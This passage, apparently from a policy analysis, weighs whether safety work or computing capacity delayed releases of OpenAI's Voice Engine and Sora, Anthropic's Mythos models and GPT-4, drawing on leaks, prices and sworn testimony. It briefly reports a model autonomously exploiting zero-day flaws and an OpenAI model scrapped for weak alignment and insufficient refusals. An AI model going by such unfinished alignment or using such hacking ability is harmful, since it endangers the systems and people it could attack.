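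Microsoft and Meta had comparable research systems. Microsoft's VALL-E, presented in January 2023, could imitate a speaker from a three-second recording. Meta's Voicebox, presented that June, needed about two seconds. Neither company released its model. Meta gave the risk of misuse as its reason, and Microsoft's researchers warned of the same risk.

These two systems add little support to OpenAI's claim, because Microsoft and Meta may never have planned to launch them. A company can also withhold a research system and still sell voice cloning. Microsoft sells a service called personal voice through its Azure cloud platform, which also uses a recording of the speaker's consent. Still, the two systems suggest that large companies with reputations to protect were more cautious about open access than startups.

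### Reasons for holding back cloning

Holding back Voice Engine would be weak evidence of restraint if OpenAI had little commercial interest in it. Preset voices already covered ChatGPT and many business uses, but OpenAI had set a launch date and a price for Voice Engine. It also applied to trademark the name on 19 March 2024, 12 days after the planned launch and 10 days before it announced the preview. A trademark application costs little, so it proves only that the company wanted to keep the option open. Its interest was clearer by September 2026, when it advertised custom voices in *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*.

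Publicity explains the announcement better than it explains the hold. OpenAI could have continued its partner tests quietly. Instead it published examples, including the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, which doctors recreated from a school video. The coverage made the product look impressive and the company look responsible. But OpenAI had already briefed reporters on a launch that would also have made news, so it did not need to cancel the launch to get attention. OpenAI also wanted publicity to persuade banks to stop using customers' voices as passwords, which fits its safety claim.

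Legal risk is harder to separate from safety, because a person whose voice is stolen is both a victim and a possible plaintiff. According to a copy of xAI's documentation published by Tech Dev Notes (2026), the company offered voice cloning only in the United States, excluding Illinois. Illinois was probably excluded because its law lets people sue companies that collect voiceprints without consent. The consent phrase that OpenAI now requires protects speakers from impersonation and the company from lawsuits.

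If a purely commercial developer would have built the same consent system to avoid being sued, the time spent building it does not count as attributable delay. However, OpenAI was apparently ready in early March 2024 to give voice cloning to 100 developers. Its existing partners had to promise by contract to get the speaker's explicit consent. Either the company considered these promises enough legal protection or it had not yet fully considered the legal risk.

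The best explanation for the start of the hold is that OpenAI showed restraint and gave up real business to do so. It had a working model, a launch date, a price and waiting competitors, and it cut the launch back after hearing objections. The direct loss in sales was probably small. If 100 developers had each bought 1,000 hours a month (both figures are invented) at $1 an hour, OpenAI would have lost about $2 million in sales by December 2025. The customers it left to ElevenLabs may have been worth more. Legal worries could also have contributed to the decision, but OpenAI has published nothing that would show how much.

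OpenAI's decision to hold the product back is more impressive than the length of the hold. Checking that a recorded phrase matches a voice sample does not sound like 21 months of work for a company of OpenAI's size. The company may have wanted to watch its partners for longer, or it may have given the product low priority after calling off the launch.

### What would settle the Voice Engine case

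Outsiders already have more records for Voice Engine than for most holds, but each is incomplete.

| Record | What outsiders know | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Launch plan | A planned launch to up to 100 developers in March 2024 | Any plan for a wide release, and the feedback that changed the first plan |
| Price | About $1 an hour | How much OpenAI expected to sell |
| Consent system | A working system by August 2026, described in OpenAI's *Text to speech* | When work on it started and finished |
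| Release conditions | Two conditions, published in March 2024 | A deadline or a test for either |

The two conditions were a check that the original speaker had knowingly taken part and a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent people. The consent recording meets the first. OpenAI does not mention the list in its developer guide, although it could be running one without saying so. Since the company set no date or standard for meeting the conditions, it could decide for itself when it had met them.

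Of the missing information, the dates when OpenAI built the consent system would be the most useful. If OpenAI started in spring 2024 and finished in late 2025, this safety work plausibly determined the release date. If a few engineers built the system in two months in autumn 2025, then for most of the hold OpenAI was not working on the safeguard it had named as a condition of release.

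## Computing capacity and price: Sora and Claude Mythos Preview

Voice Engine was cheap to run, so a shortage of computing capacity hardly explains why OpenAI withheld it. The largest models are expensive to run because every request uses chips that the developer could otherwise use for training, research or older products. A developer without enough chips can't offer such a model to everybody, even if it is safe. Demand for AI has outgrown the supply of chips, so a shortage of computing capacity is probably the most common concurrent cause of a late release.

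Technology analyst Ben Thompson explained the trade-off in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*. Chips cost far more than the electricity they use, so a company that owns them keeps them busy and must decide what work to give them. Serving one group of customers means turning another away. Thompson quoted Microsoft's finance chief, who suggested that the company's cloud business would have grown by over 40 per cent if it had received all the new chips from two quarters. Microsoft gave priority to its own products and research instead.

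Developers usually charge by the token, a fragment of text a little shorter than a word on average. Suppose a new model needs *k* times as much computing per token as the old one, and a share *s* of current usage moves to it. Then

extra computing needed, as a share of current use = *s* × (*k* − 1)

If a tenth of usage moves to a new model that needs five times as much computing, the developer needs 40 per cent more computing. If the new model needs only twice as much, the developer needs 10 per cent more. A developer with 10 per cent to spare could let a tenth of its usage move to the model that needs twice as much, but only 2.5 per cent to the one that needs five times as much. The formula leaves out new customers, so it understates the extra computing needed.

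Outsiders rarely know how many chips a company has free, but they can look for signs of a shortage.

| Evidence | What it suggests | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| High price per token | The model is costly to run | The price includes profit |
| Tight usage limits | The developer is rationing computing | Limits also discourage abuse |
| Frequent outages | Demand exceeds capacity | Software faults cause outages too |
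| New capacity contracts | The developer expects a shortage | The chips may arrive years later |
| Release soon after a large price cut | Cost was holding up the release | Safety work may have ended at the same time |

### Sora and Movie Gen

OpenAI previewed Sora, its video generator, on 15 February 2024 and released it on 9 December, 298 days later. At the preview, the company said it would take several safety steps before adding Sora to its products. In March, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told the Wall Street Journal that Sora would come out that year, possibly within months. She said OpenAI would not release anything that might affect elections if it lacked confidence in it. But she also said Sora was much more expensive to run than the company's other products.

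On 31 October, 39 days before Sora launched, a Reddit user asked what was holding it up. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, replied that the company still had to perfect the model, get safety and impersonation right, and scale up its computing. He gave no dates for any of these, so his reply does not show which one determined when Sora could launch.

The December release is better evidence than these remarks. OpenAI launched Sora Turbo, a version it described as significantly faster than the February model, and capped the number of videos each subscriber could make. Even so, it had to stop new sign-ups within hours, and Sam Altman said the company had underestimated demand. OpenAI had therefore spent part of the ten months making Sora cheaper to run, and still did not have enough servers at launch.

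Impersonation, the safety problem Weil named, was also unsolved at launch. OpenAI limited uploads of pictures of people and said it would widen access as it improved its protections against deepfakes. It could have launched with the same restriction months earlier, so the impersonation work probably did not set the December date. Other safety work may have contributed to the timing, because outside red teamers tested Sora from September until December, according to its system card. The launch also came 34 days after the American election that Murati probably had in mind. Even without the safety work, Sora would probably have come out at most a few weeks earlier, because the faster model and the servers were barely ready in December.

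Meta showed a similar model, Movie Gen, in October 2024 but did not release it. Chris Cox, its chief product officer, wrote that Movie Gen was not ready as a product because it was still expensive and took too long to generate a video. Meta had little to gain from admitting this, so the explanation is fairly credible, and OpenAI faced the same costs. However, Runway and Luma, two much smaller companies, were already selling video generators by the summer of 2024. High costs made it hard to offer a good video model to millions of subscribers, but they did not make it impossible to release one.

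OpenAI released Sora 2 in September 2025 with its own social app, then announced in March 2026 that it would close the app. The company was concentrating on coding tools and business customers at the time, and OpenAI did not give safety as the reason for the closure. Press reports linked it to the computing that video used, so computing capacity apparently remained a problem for Sora months after its release.

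### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

Anthropic let its staff use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to its *System Card* (2026). It first spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's own systems, a step it had never taken before. On 7 April it announced that it would not make the model generally available, "largely" because of Mythos Preview's hacking skills. In tests, it had found and exploited previously unknown flaws, called zero-days, in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Attackers can use this ability to break into systems, though it also helps defenders find and fix flaws.

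Anthropic therefore gave the model to companies that maintain important software, including Apple, Microsoft and Google. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations and offered up to $100 million in free usage, according to its *Project Glasswing* page. Partners could use the model through Anthropic's API and three large cloud services for $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, so by 7 April Anthropic had a price and a way to sell it. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company was also using Mythos Preview heavily for coding and generating data, so it gave up outside sales while still using the model for its own work.

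According to a footnote in the system card, the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's published rules for handling dangerous models. The restriction was voluntary, which makes it look more like restraint. But it also means that no rule set the conditions for ending it, so outsiders had no published test to check.

An accidental leak provides unusually good evidence of Anthropic's thinking before it announced Mythos. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 26 March that Anthropic had left a draft blog post about the model in a public data store. According to the draft, the company had finished training Mythos and planned to release it first to a small group of early users, to give defenders a head start. Anthropic also wrote that the model was expensive to run and not ready for general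 release. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) quoted Anthropic as calling Mythos "very expensive for us to serve" and saying it was working to make the model "much more efficient before any general release".

Anthropic gave both reasons in this draft, which it wrote before anyone had accused it of using safety as an excuse. Anthropic wrote the draft for possible publication, so it is not a private admission. Still, the last phrase describes non-safety work that Anthropic meant to finish before a general release. Outsiders are unlikely to get a much clearer sign of a concurrent cause.

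### The critics' case and Anthropic's reply

Two days after the announcement, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) described a memo in which OpenAI claimed a lead in computing capacity. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI put its own 2025 capacity at 1.9 gigawatts, measured by the power the computers draw, and estimated Anthropic's at 1.4. OpenAI also referred investors to Thompson's suggestion that a capacity shortage had led Anthropic to limit Mythos to partners.

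OpenAI had an interest in this explanation, since both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. The memo estimated Anthropic's capacity but contained no inside information about its decision. Thompson discussed the memo in his article the following week, so the two are not independent sources.

Other evidence of a shortage came from Anthropic's products. Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?* noted that Claude had suffered outages and that Anthropic had cut support for some outside agent software. Some customers complained that Claude had become worse and suspected Anthropic of moving computing capacity to Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* reported that the company had changed how much reasoning its coding tool did by default but denied any link to Mythos or a lack of capacity. A shortage is still plausible because Anthropic was growing quickly.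 Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in early April, according to Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic's new AI model?*.

When reporters asked about the memo, Anthropic referred them to remarks by its finance chief, Krishna Rao, about a new agreement with Google and Broadcom. Rao had called it the company's largest computing commitment so far, made "to keep pace with this unprecedented growth". His remarks neither confirm nor deny OpenAI's explanation. The agreement would supply about 3.5 gigawatts from 2027, so it could not have helped Anthropic serve Mythos in 2026. Anthropic answered more directly elsewhere, attributing the restriction purely to safety, according to *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026), published in May. That is a stronger claim than the system card's "largely", and it is hard to reconcile with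 the leaked draft.

Thompson's argument was more careful than OpenAI's use of it. He supported letting defenders use Mythos to fix software, but he thought a wide release would have made Anthropic's computing shortage much worse, particularly if it had included Mythos in flat-fee subscriptions, which don't charge per token. He also pointed out that limited access makes distillation harder, meaning the training of a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Protecting Mythos from copying would have been another commercial reason to keep it from the public.

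The capacity argument explains Anthropic's treatment of subscribers better than its treatment of customers who pay per token. A subscriber who switches to a model that needs five times as much computing costs the company more and pays nothing extra. A business buying tokens at $25 and $125 pays five times what it paid for Opus, Anthropic's earlier flagship. If Mythos needs about five times as much computing as Opus, the company would earn about as much from each chip as before. Anthropic could have sold Mythos to any business at that price and limited the amount. Instead it chose customers by their role in securing software, as one would expect if its safety explanation were true.

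Anthropic's offer of up to $100 million in free usage does not show that it had spare computing capacity. At $30 billion a year, the company earned that much in little more than a day.

### What Anthropic released in June

On 9 June Anthropic launched two models built on the same underlying system, Claude Fable 5 for everybody and Claude Mythos 5 for selected partners. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the models were identical apart from their safeguards. Fable 5 uses classifiers, programs that sort requests, to detect prompts about hacking, biology, chemistry, distillation or building advanced AI. The system either refuses a flagged request or passes it to the weaker Opus 4.8.

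Both models cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60 per cent less than Mythos Preview. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* noted that this was twice the price of Opus 4.8. Subscribers could use Fable 5 at no extra cost only until 22 June, and Anthropic said it would extend that period if it had the capacity.

Each explanation predicts some of these facts.

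| Fact | If capacity held up the release | If safety held up the release |
|---|---|---|
| The March draft promised greater efficiency before general release | Expected | Possible, but not predicted |
| The price fell by 60 per cent | Expected | Possible, but not predicted |
| Free use for subscribers depended on capacity | Expected | Possible, but not predicted |
| The public version had filters for hacking and biology | Not predicted | Expected |
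| Only vetted partners could use the version without those filters, at the same price | Not predicted | Expected |

If price is a fair guide to cost, the June models needed about twice as much computing per token as Opus, compared with five times for the preview. By the earlier formula, moving a tenth of usage to the new model would have required 10 per cent more computing, compared with 40 per cent for the preview. The leaked draft suggests the preview was expensive to run, though its price may have included an unusually large profit.

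Anthropic had also found more computing power by then. In May it signed a contract with SpaceX for the capacity of the Colossus 1 data centre, which was to provide more than 300 megawatts within a month. That is about a fifth of OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's total capacity in 2025. Safety work progressed over the same weeks. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April, it said it was testing new protections against hacking on this less capable model before any wide release of models like Mythos. The efficiency work, the new servers and the filters could all have been ready at about the same time.

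Computing capacity does not explain why Anthropic still restricts the unfiltered version. The two June models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, should cost about the same to run, yet Anthropic sold Fable 5 to everybody and Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. The filters saved little computing, because at least 95 per cent of early Fable 5 sessions ran entirely on the new model (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic kept the restriction as prices fell. In September it made Fable 5.1 generally available but limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Mythos 5.2 is cheaper still, at $8 and $40, but Anthropic offers it only to approved security specialists and life scientists, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

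That doesn't settle what held up the public release until June. Anthropic could have been ready to serve everyone in May and waited for the filters, or finished the filters in May and waited for cheaper models and more servers. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Fortune that the safeguards might block some harmless requests at first, and that the company would improve them after launch because it wanted to make the model available safely "as soon as we could". If so, Anthropic released Fable 5 with filters it still considered too strict, which is weak evidence that the filters were among the last things to be ready. But Penn was promoting a new product, and a company that had just acquired enough servers might have said the same.

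In Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Thompson later asked why Anthropic released Fable at all if Mythos was so dangerous. The obvious answer is that Fable had filters, but that does not fully fit Anthropic's original plan to give defenders a head start. In *Claude Mythos #2*, thezvi noted that Anthropic expected the defensive work to last many months and promised a progress report after 90 days, which would have been 6 July. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, 27 days earlier, so it did not wait for the defensive work to end. Either the filters made waiting unnecessary, or Anthropic was less willing to wait than it had sounded in April.

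### The government's suspension

Three days after the launch, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. It did so in response to a US export control directive, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that the company disabled the models for everyone because it is hard to restrict use by nationality. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

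These 19 days should not count toward Anthropic's own hold, because the company had already released the models and the government decided that people should stop using them. The suspension also made the evidence about capacity harder to interpret. Subscribers were supposed to have about two weeks of free access to Fable 5 but got about three days before the shutdown, so outsiders could not see whether Anthropic would have coped with two weeks of heavy demand or whether it would have extended the offer.

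### Whether the danger was real

Anthropic built Mythos Preview, ran most of the tests and benefited from the impression that its model was uniquely powerful, so an independent check matters. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published one in April 2026. Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises. In a simulated 32-step attack to take control of a company network, it was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next-best model.

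The institute warned that its simulated network had no human defenders or security software responding to the attack. Mythos Preview might therefore fail against a well-protected company, but the results show that Anthropic had not invented the danger. Google, a direct competitor, also joined the defensive programme, which it had little reason to do if it thought the threat was imaginary.

Still, these results are almost no help in determining whether safety or capacity set the June date, because the model would score 73 per cent on the exercises whether Anthropic was waiting for filters or for servers. They are, however, evidence against the accusation that Anthropic exaggerated the danger to hide a product problem.

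Other companies' behaviour is slightly more helpful. In late April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards, and the institute found that the model could complete the same simulated attack in two of ten attempts. OpenAI, which claimed to have more computing capacity than Anthropic, thus released a model with similar hacking skills more than six weeks before Fable 5. Anthropic may have taken longer because it was more cautious or because it was shorter of servers. But OpenAI also limited access to the strongest hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra in September, so even a developer with plenty of computing capacity may restrict such a model.

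### How long safety delayed the release

In October 2026 Dario Amodei, answering a critic on X, included Mythos in a list of nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially. By his account, as reported in *"I take responsibility"* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when stronger protections against hacking were in place. Amodei thought the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk" of a several-month lead.

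The article's headline gives the length as four months. The release on 9 June came 105 days, or about three and a half months, after the first internal use on 24 February. But the February model was an early version, and the leaked draft shows only that training had finished by 26 March. Anthropic also never released Mythos Preview to the public. Fable 5 was a newer, cheaper model, and some of the time went into building it.

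If Anthropic had considered only its commercial interests, it might have opened sales on 7 April, when it had a finished model, a price and four places to sell it. The delay attributable to safety would then be 63 days. If it would have waited for an efficient model, and that model was ready on 15 May (an invented date), the delay would be 25 days. If the efficient model or the servers were ready only on 9 June, the delay would be zero.

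The answer probably differs by type of customer.

| Who was waiting | Other obstacle in April | Delay attributable to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses paying per token | Few servers, though high prices and limits could have rationed them | Up to 63 days |
| Subscribers paying a flat fee | The model cost too much to include | Possibly none |
| People who want the model without hacking filters | None visible since June | Still growing |

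Both explanations can therefore be true. Safety probably kept Mythos from some businesses that Anthropic could have served in April, and it still keeps the unfiltered version from the public. Ordinary subscribers might have waited until about June even without the safety hold. Amodei's account is most convincing for the businesses, which would also have paid the most. The hold may therefore have cost Anthropic significant revenue even if it delayed the model very little for most users.

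## Insiders' accounts: testers, leaks and sworn testimony

People who worked at a company may know whether its safety review could hold back a release, which prices, contracts and release dates don't show. A review can delay a launch only if the company would wait for the result and act on a bad one. If managers set the date first and fit the testing into the remaining time, the safety work doesn't delay the release, however good the testers are. Most public accounts of this concern OpenAI. Some come from people who spoke anonymously to newspapers, and others from former insiders who testified in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company.

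### The testers' six months

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety testing. GPT-4's testers had six months, while those working on o3, a model OpenAI was about to launch, had only days, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Sources blamed competition from Meta, Google and xAI. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, based on the same report, adds that GPT-4's testers did not find some dangerous capabilities until two months into their work.

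This supports part of OpenAI's claim about GPT-4. The testers' six months match the figure in the launch announcement, and the late discovery shows that the extra time was useful, because a few days of testing would probably have missed the problem. The sources were critics of OpenAI and had no wish to flatter it, but they did have a reason to make GPT-4's testing sound thorough, since the contrast made o3's look worse. They may also have been repeating OpenAI's published figure.

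Because testing can overlap with product work, a longer test can cause a shorter delay. In a hypothetical example, one model's testers work for 180 days alongside product work that takes 175, so testing delays the launch by five days. Another model's testers start only when the product is finished and need seven days, so testing delays that launch by seven, although the first group had about 25 times as long to test.

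GPT-4 resembles the first model. If the six months began in mid-September 2022, the testers made their discovery around mid-November, before ChatGPT was released and OpenAI could train GPT-4 on feedback from its users. The company then had four months to fix the problem while it finished the product, so the discovery may not have delayed the launch.

One source told the Financial Times that testing had been more thorough when the technology was less important, and that OpenAI now wanted to release models faster because demand had grown. If so, OpenAI tested GPT-4 for a long time partly because it had less to lose by waiting in 2022 than it would have had in 2025.

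OpenAI did not deny that testing had become shorter, but said it had automated some of the tests. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A former technical employee also objected that OpenAI tested checkpoints instead of the final model, and OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to it. If testers worked on earlier checkpoints, some of o3's safety work may have started well before the few days the sources described.

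OpenAI had also promised to test for misuse by giving models extra training in dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, to see how much harm they could do. The Financial Times reported that the company had done this only with older, less capable models. If so, these tests could not have delayed the release of its more capable ones.

### The launch party for GPT-4o

GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new framework for testing dangerous abilities. Testers squeezed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees, the Sun Journal reported. OpenAI had sent out invitations to the launch party before the safety team ran its tests. "We basically failed at the process," a source said, according to Windows Central.

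The party invitations are weak evidence, because OpenAI could have cancelled the party. It matters more whether a bad result would have delayed the launch. That was never tested, because staff expected the model to pass and it did launch. But a week left almost no time to fix a serious fault, and launching the day before Google's developer conference had obvious commercial value. Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had taken second place to products.

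OpenAI's outside testers had worked on GPT-4o since its early checkpoints, so they may have probed the model for months. The formal evaluations took a week and added very little to the schedule. The interval between GPT-4o's pre-training and release therefore probably contained little delay for safety, which makes the model a more useful comparison for GPT-4.

OpenAI's review bodies had limited formal power at the time. In May 2024 the company said that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed reports on models' capabilities and made recommendations before release, according to a letter to Altman from members of Congress Warren and Trahan. Managers can overrule its recommendations. That September OpenAI gave a board committee the authority to delay launches over safety concerns, as Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*. The committee still depends on testers having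 enough time to find problems, and seven months later the Financial Times published its account of the shortened tests.

### GPT-4 in Bing before its release

GPT-4 went through an older body, the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft, its partner and investor. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that the two companies had set up the board's processes in 2021. They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product, and Microsoft said they had applied the process to GPT-4.

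Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified in May 2026 that Microsoft had used a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the board evaluated it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she said the model posed no huge risk, but that the company should establish reliable habits before the technology became more powerful.

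The New Yorker had described the same episode a month earlier, and Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) recounts its findings. Microsoft ran the test in 2022, against OpenAI's advice and without the board's clearance. Tasha McCauley, a director of OpenAI, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Microsoft had told the New York Times that the Indian tests did not involve GPT-4, but after the New Yorker published its article, the company confirmed that they did. This confirmation is the best evidence for the episode because it contradicts Microsoft's earlier denial.

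The safety board therefore failed to hold back Microsoft. This is weaker evidence about OpenAI's own restraint, since OpenAI apparently wanted to wait and Microsoft did not. A similar disagreement followed a few months later, when OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of launching a chatbot based on the unreleased GPT-4, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. Microsoft announced the new Bing on 7 February 2023 anyway, and later confirmed that it had been running on GPT-4.

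These dates shorten the period in which GPT-4 was unavailable to the public. The February date is firm, but the date of the Indian test is uncertain. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* found that Microsoft was publicly testing a chatbot called Sidney there in November 2022. However, Microsoft told Semafor in February 2023 that it had been testing chat features in India since late 2020 with earlier models, so Sidney was not necessarily running GPT-4. November is therefore listed in the table as a possible date. The table's last column starts on 14 September 2022, six months before the official launch.

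| First use by the public | Days after pre-training ended | Days into the "six months" |
|---|---|---|
| Test in India, if it used GPT-4 in November 2022 | 62 to 121 | 48 to 77 |
| New Bing, 7 February 2023 | 160 to 190 | 146 |
| OpenAI's own release, 14 March 2023 | 195 to 225 | 181 |

The six months OpenAI claimed become less than five if the count ends at the launch of the new Bing, and between seven and 11 weeks if it ends at a test in November.

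Yet early use also helps OpenAI's case. Microsoft should not have been able to offer GPT-4 to the public in February if OpenAI needed until March just to finish it. Microsoft is the closest real example of the purely commercial developer in the formula for attributable delay, because it had a version of the same model and was in more of a hurry. If OpenAI would otherwise have launched on the same day as Microsoft, it delayed GPT-4 by 35 days for safety.

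That figure is only a rough guide. Microsoft had its own servers, and it first opened the new Bing to a small group of users. The chatbot also behaved so strangely in long conversations that Microsoft limited each one to five turns. After seeing those first weeks, a developer interested only in sales might have chosen to wait and keep working on the model. Still, 35 days falls within the zero to three and a half months that the training dates allow.

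### A review that depended on who insisted

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described a different, new model in a video deposition recorded before the trial. She said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided the model did not need review by the Deployment Safety Board. She testified that his statement was untrue, as Peters reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*. She had checked with Jason Kwon, who ran the legal department, and then made sure the safety board reviewed the model.

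*Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, and credits the New Yorker with the identification. Murati's testimony is therefore not directly about GPT-4's six months. It shows that a senior manager could at least try to bypass the board with a model, and that another could stop him. Her account does not suggest that the review she secured delayed the launch.

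Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, gave the court a harsher version, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. He asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, whether a nonprofit's board should accept such conduct. Schizer said it should not, even if the model turned out to be safe, the Piedmont Exedra reported. But Schizer was an expert witness, paid $1,500 an hour, and his opinion assumed that Molo's facts were true. His answer is no evidence that OpenAI skipped the review, and Murati's testimony contradicts that claim.

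*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that Altman told OpenAI's directors in winter 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, later learned that it had approved only one. If her account is right, the safety board did not simply approve whatever OpenAI submitted, though it may have held back the other two enhancements or not finished reviewing them. Either way, Altman's statement to the directors would have been inaccurate, so outsiders should be cautious when a company says a model "passed" its review.

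### How far to trust the witnesses

A witness who lies under oath risks prosecution, and the other side can try to expose mistakes and bias in cross-examination, but neither protects against honest errors of memory. Campbell and Murati described events from 2022 and 2023 several years later, after a public fight over Altman's dismissal and return had given everyone involved a reason to revisit them.

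Lawyers also decide what a jury hears. Musk wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages and the removal of Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, while OpenAI argued that he was trying to damage a competitor of his own company, xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Musk's side had a strong incentive to choose testimony that made Altman look dishonest and little incentive to ask when GPT-4 would have launched without its safety work. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) described the argument in court as largely about whether either man could be trusted to put safety ahead of money and control.

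| Account | Reasons to believe it | Reasons for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous testers, 2025 | OpenAI accepted that testing had become shorter | Readers can't judge their roles or motives |
| Campbell | Oath, cross-examination, and concessions to OpenAI | She had joined a court brief in Musk's case |
| Murati | Oath, and criticism of Musk as well as Altman | She runs a rival AI company, and lawyers chose the excerpts |
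| Microsoft on India | It reversed its own denial | The exact date and the version of GPT-4 remain unclear |

Campbell's concessions make her more believable. Musk's lawyers called her as a witness, yet she played down the danger of the Indian test and agreed under questioning that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. She was also one of the 12 former employees behind the April 2025 brief. Another, Markov, told Fortune (2025) that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won, because much of his savings was in OpenAI shares. That makes a financial motive less likely for him, but it isn't evidence about Campbell's motives.

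A third member of the group, Jacob Hilton, told the New Yorker that the Indian test had been "kind of completely ignored". The magazine's account and the trial testimony therefore draw partly on the same circle of former colleagues, so they are not fully independent.

Murati said that Altman had undermined her and that Musk had created chaos among OpenAI's executives, so her testimony did not simply support one party. But Field, in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, concluded that her documents mostly confused her own account of Altman's dismissal. The dismissal is a separate episode from the GPT-4 Turbo review, but that confusion is a reason to seek the board's records as well as her recollection.

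The verdict did not settle any of this. On 18 May 2026 the jury took about two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, without ruling on the merits of his complaint, Fortune (2026) reported. The jury's decision was advisory, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, but the judge adopted it. The jurors had to decide whether any harm to Musk came before cut-off dates that fell between August 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). All of those dates came before GPT-4's release and probably before the Indian test, so the jury did not need to decide whether OpenAI had followed its safety procedures. Musk said he would appeal.

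### Company officials under oath

Current employees have also testified about delays. On 5 October 2026 Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta under oath. She asked them to promise not to release a model that failed an internal test or an evaluation by outsiders the company had not chosen. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, replied that the company would not launch models it considered unsafe. She added that it had delayed launches to strengthen safeguards and would do so again, according to ABC Color's *Las empresas de IA defienden sus controles de seguridad* (2026).

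Her statement is sworn, but it is easy to make because it would be true even if OpenAI had only once postponed a minor feature by a day. In ABC Color's account, she named neither a model nor a date. She also didn't have to face an opposing lawyer who had the company's internal messages. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026) reported that Menin was sometimes frustrated by the lack of direct answers, and that she said three of the companies, including OpenAI, had agreed to appear only after the council threatened to subpoena them.

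Another OpenAI executive, Tom Duff Gordon, was more specific when British MPs questioned him that month. He said the company had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't refuse enough" and its alignment had not progressed far enough, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. He offered this as proof that OpenAI takes safety seriously, so he had a reason to favour a safety explanation. But because he named a model and a fault, outsiders can compare his account with what OpenAI had planned to release and when.

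## Launch plans made before the delay: Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the 2026 pauses

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the model Duff Gordon described to MPs, in October 2026. A launch plan made before a company found a safety problem is the best evidence outsiders can get about a hold. To set a launch date, the company has to estimate when the model, the servers and the marketing will all be ready, so the planned date is its own estimate of when it would have released the model without the hold. If the company then finds a problem and launches later, the delay is roughly the gap between the planned and actual dates.

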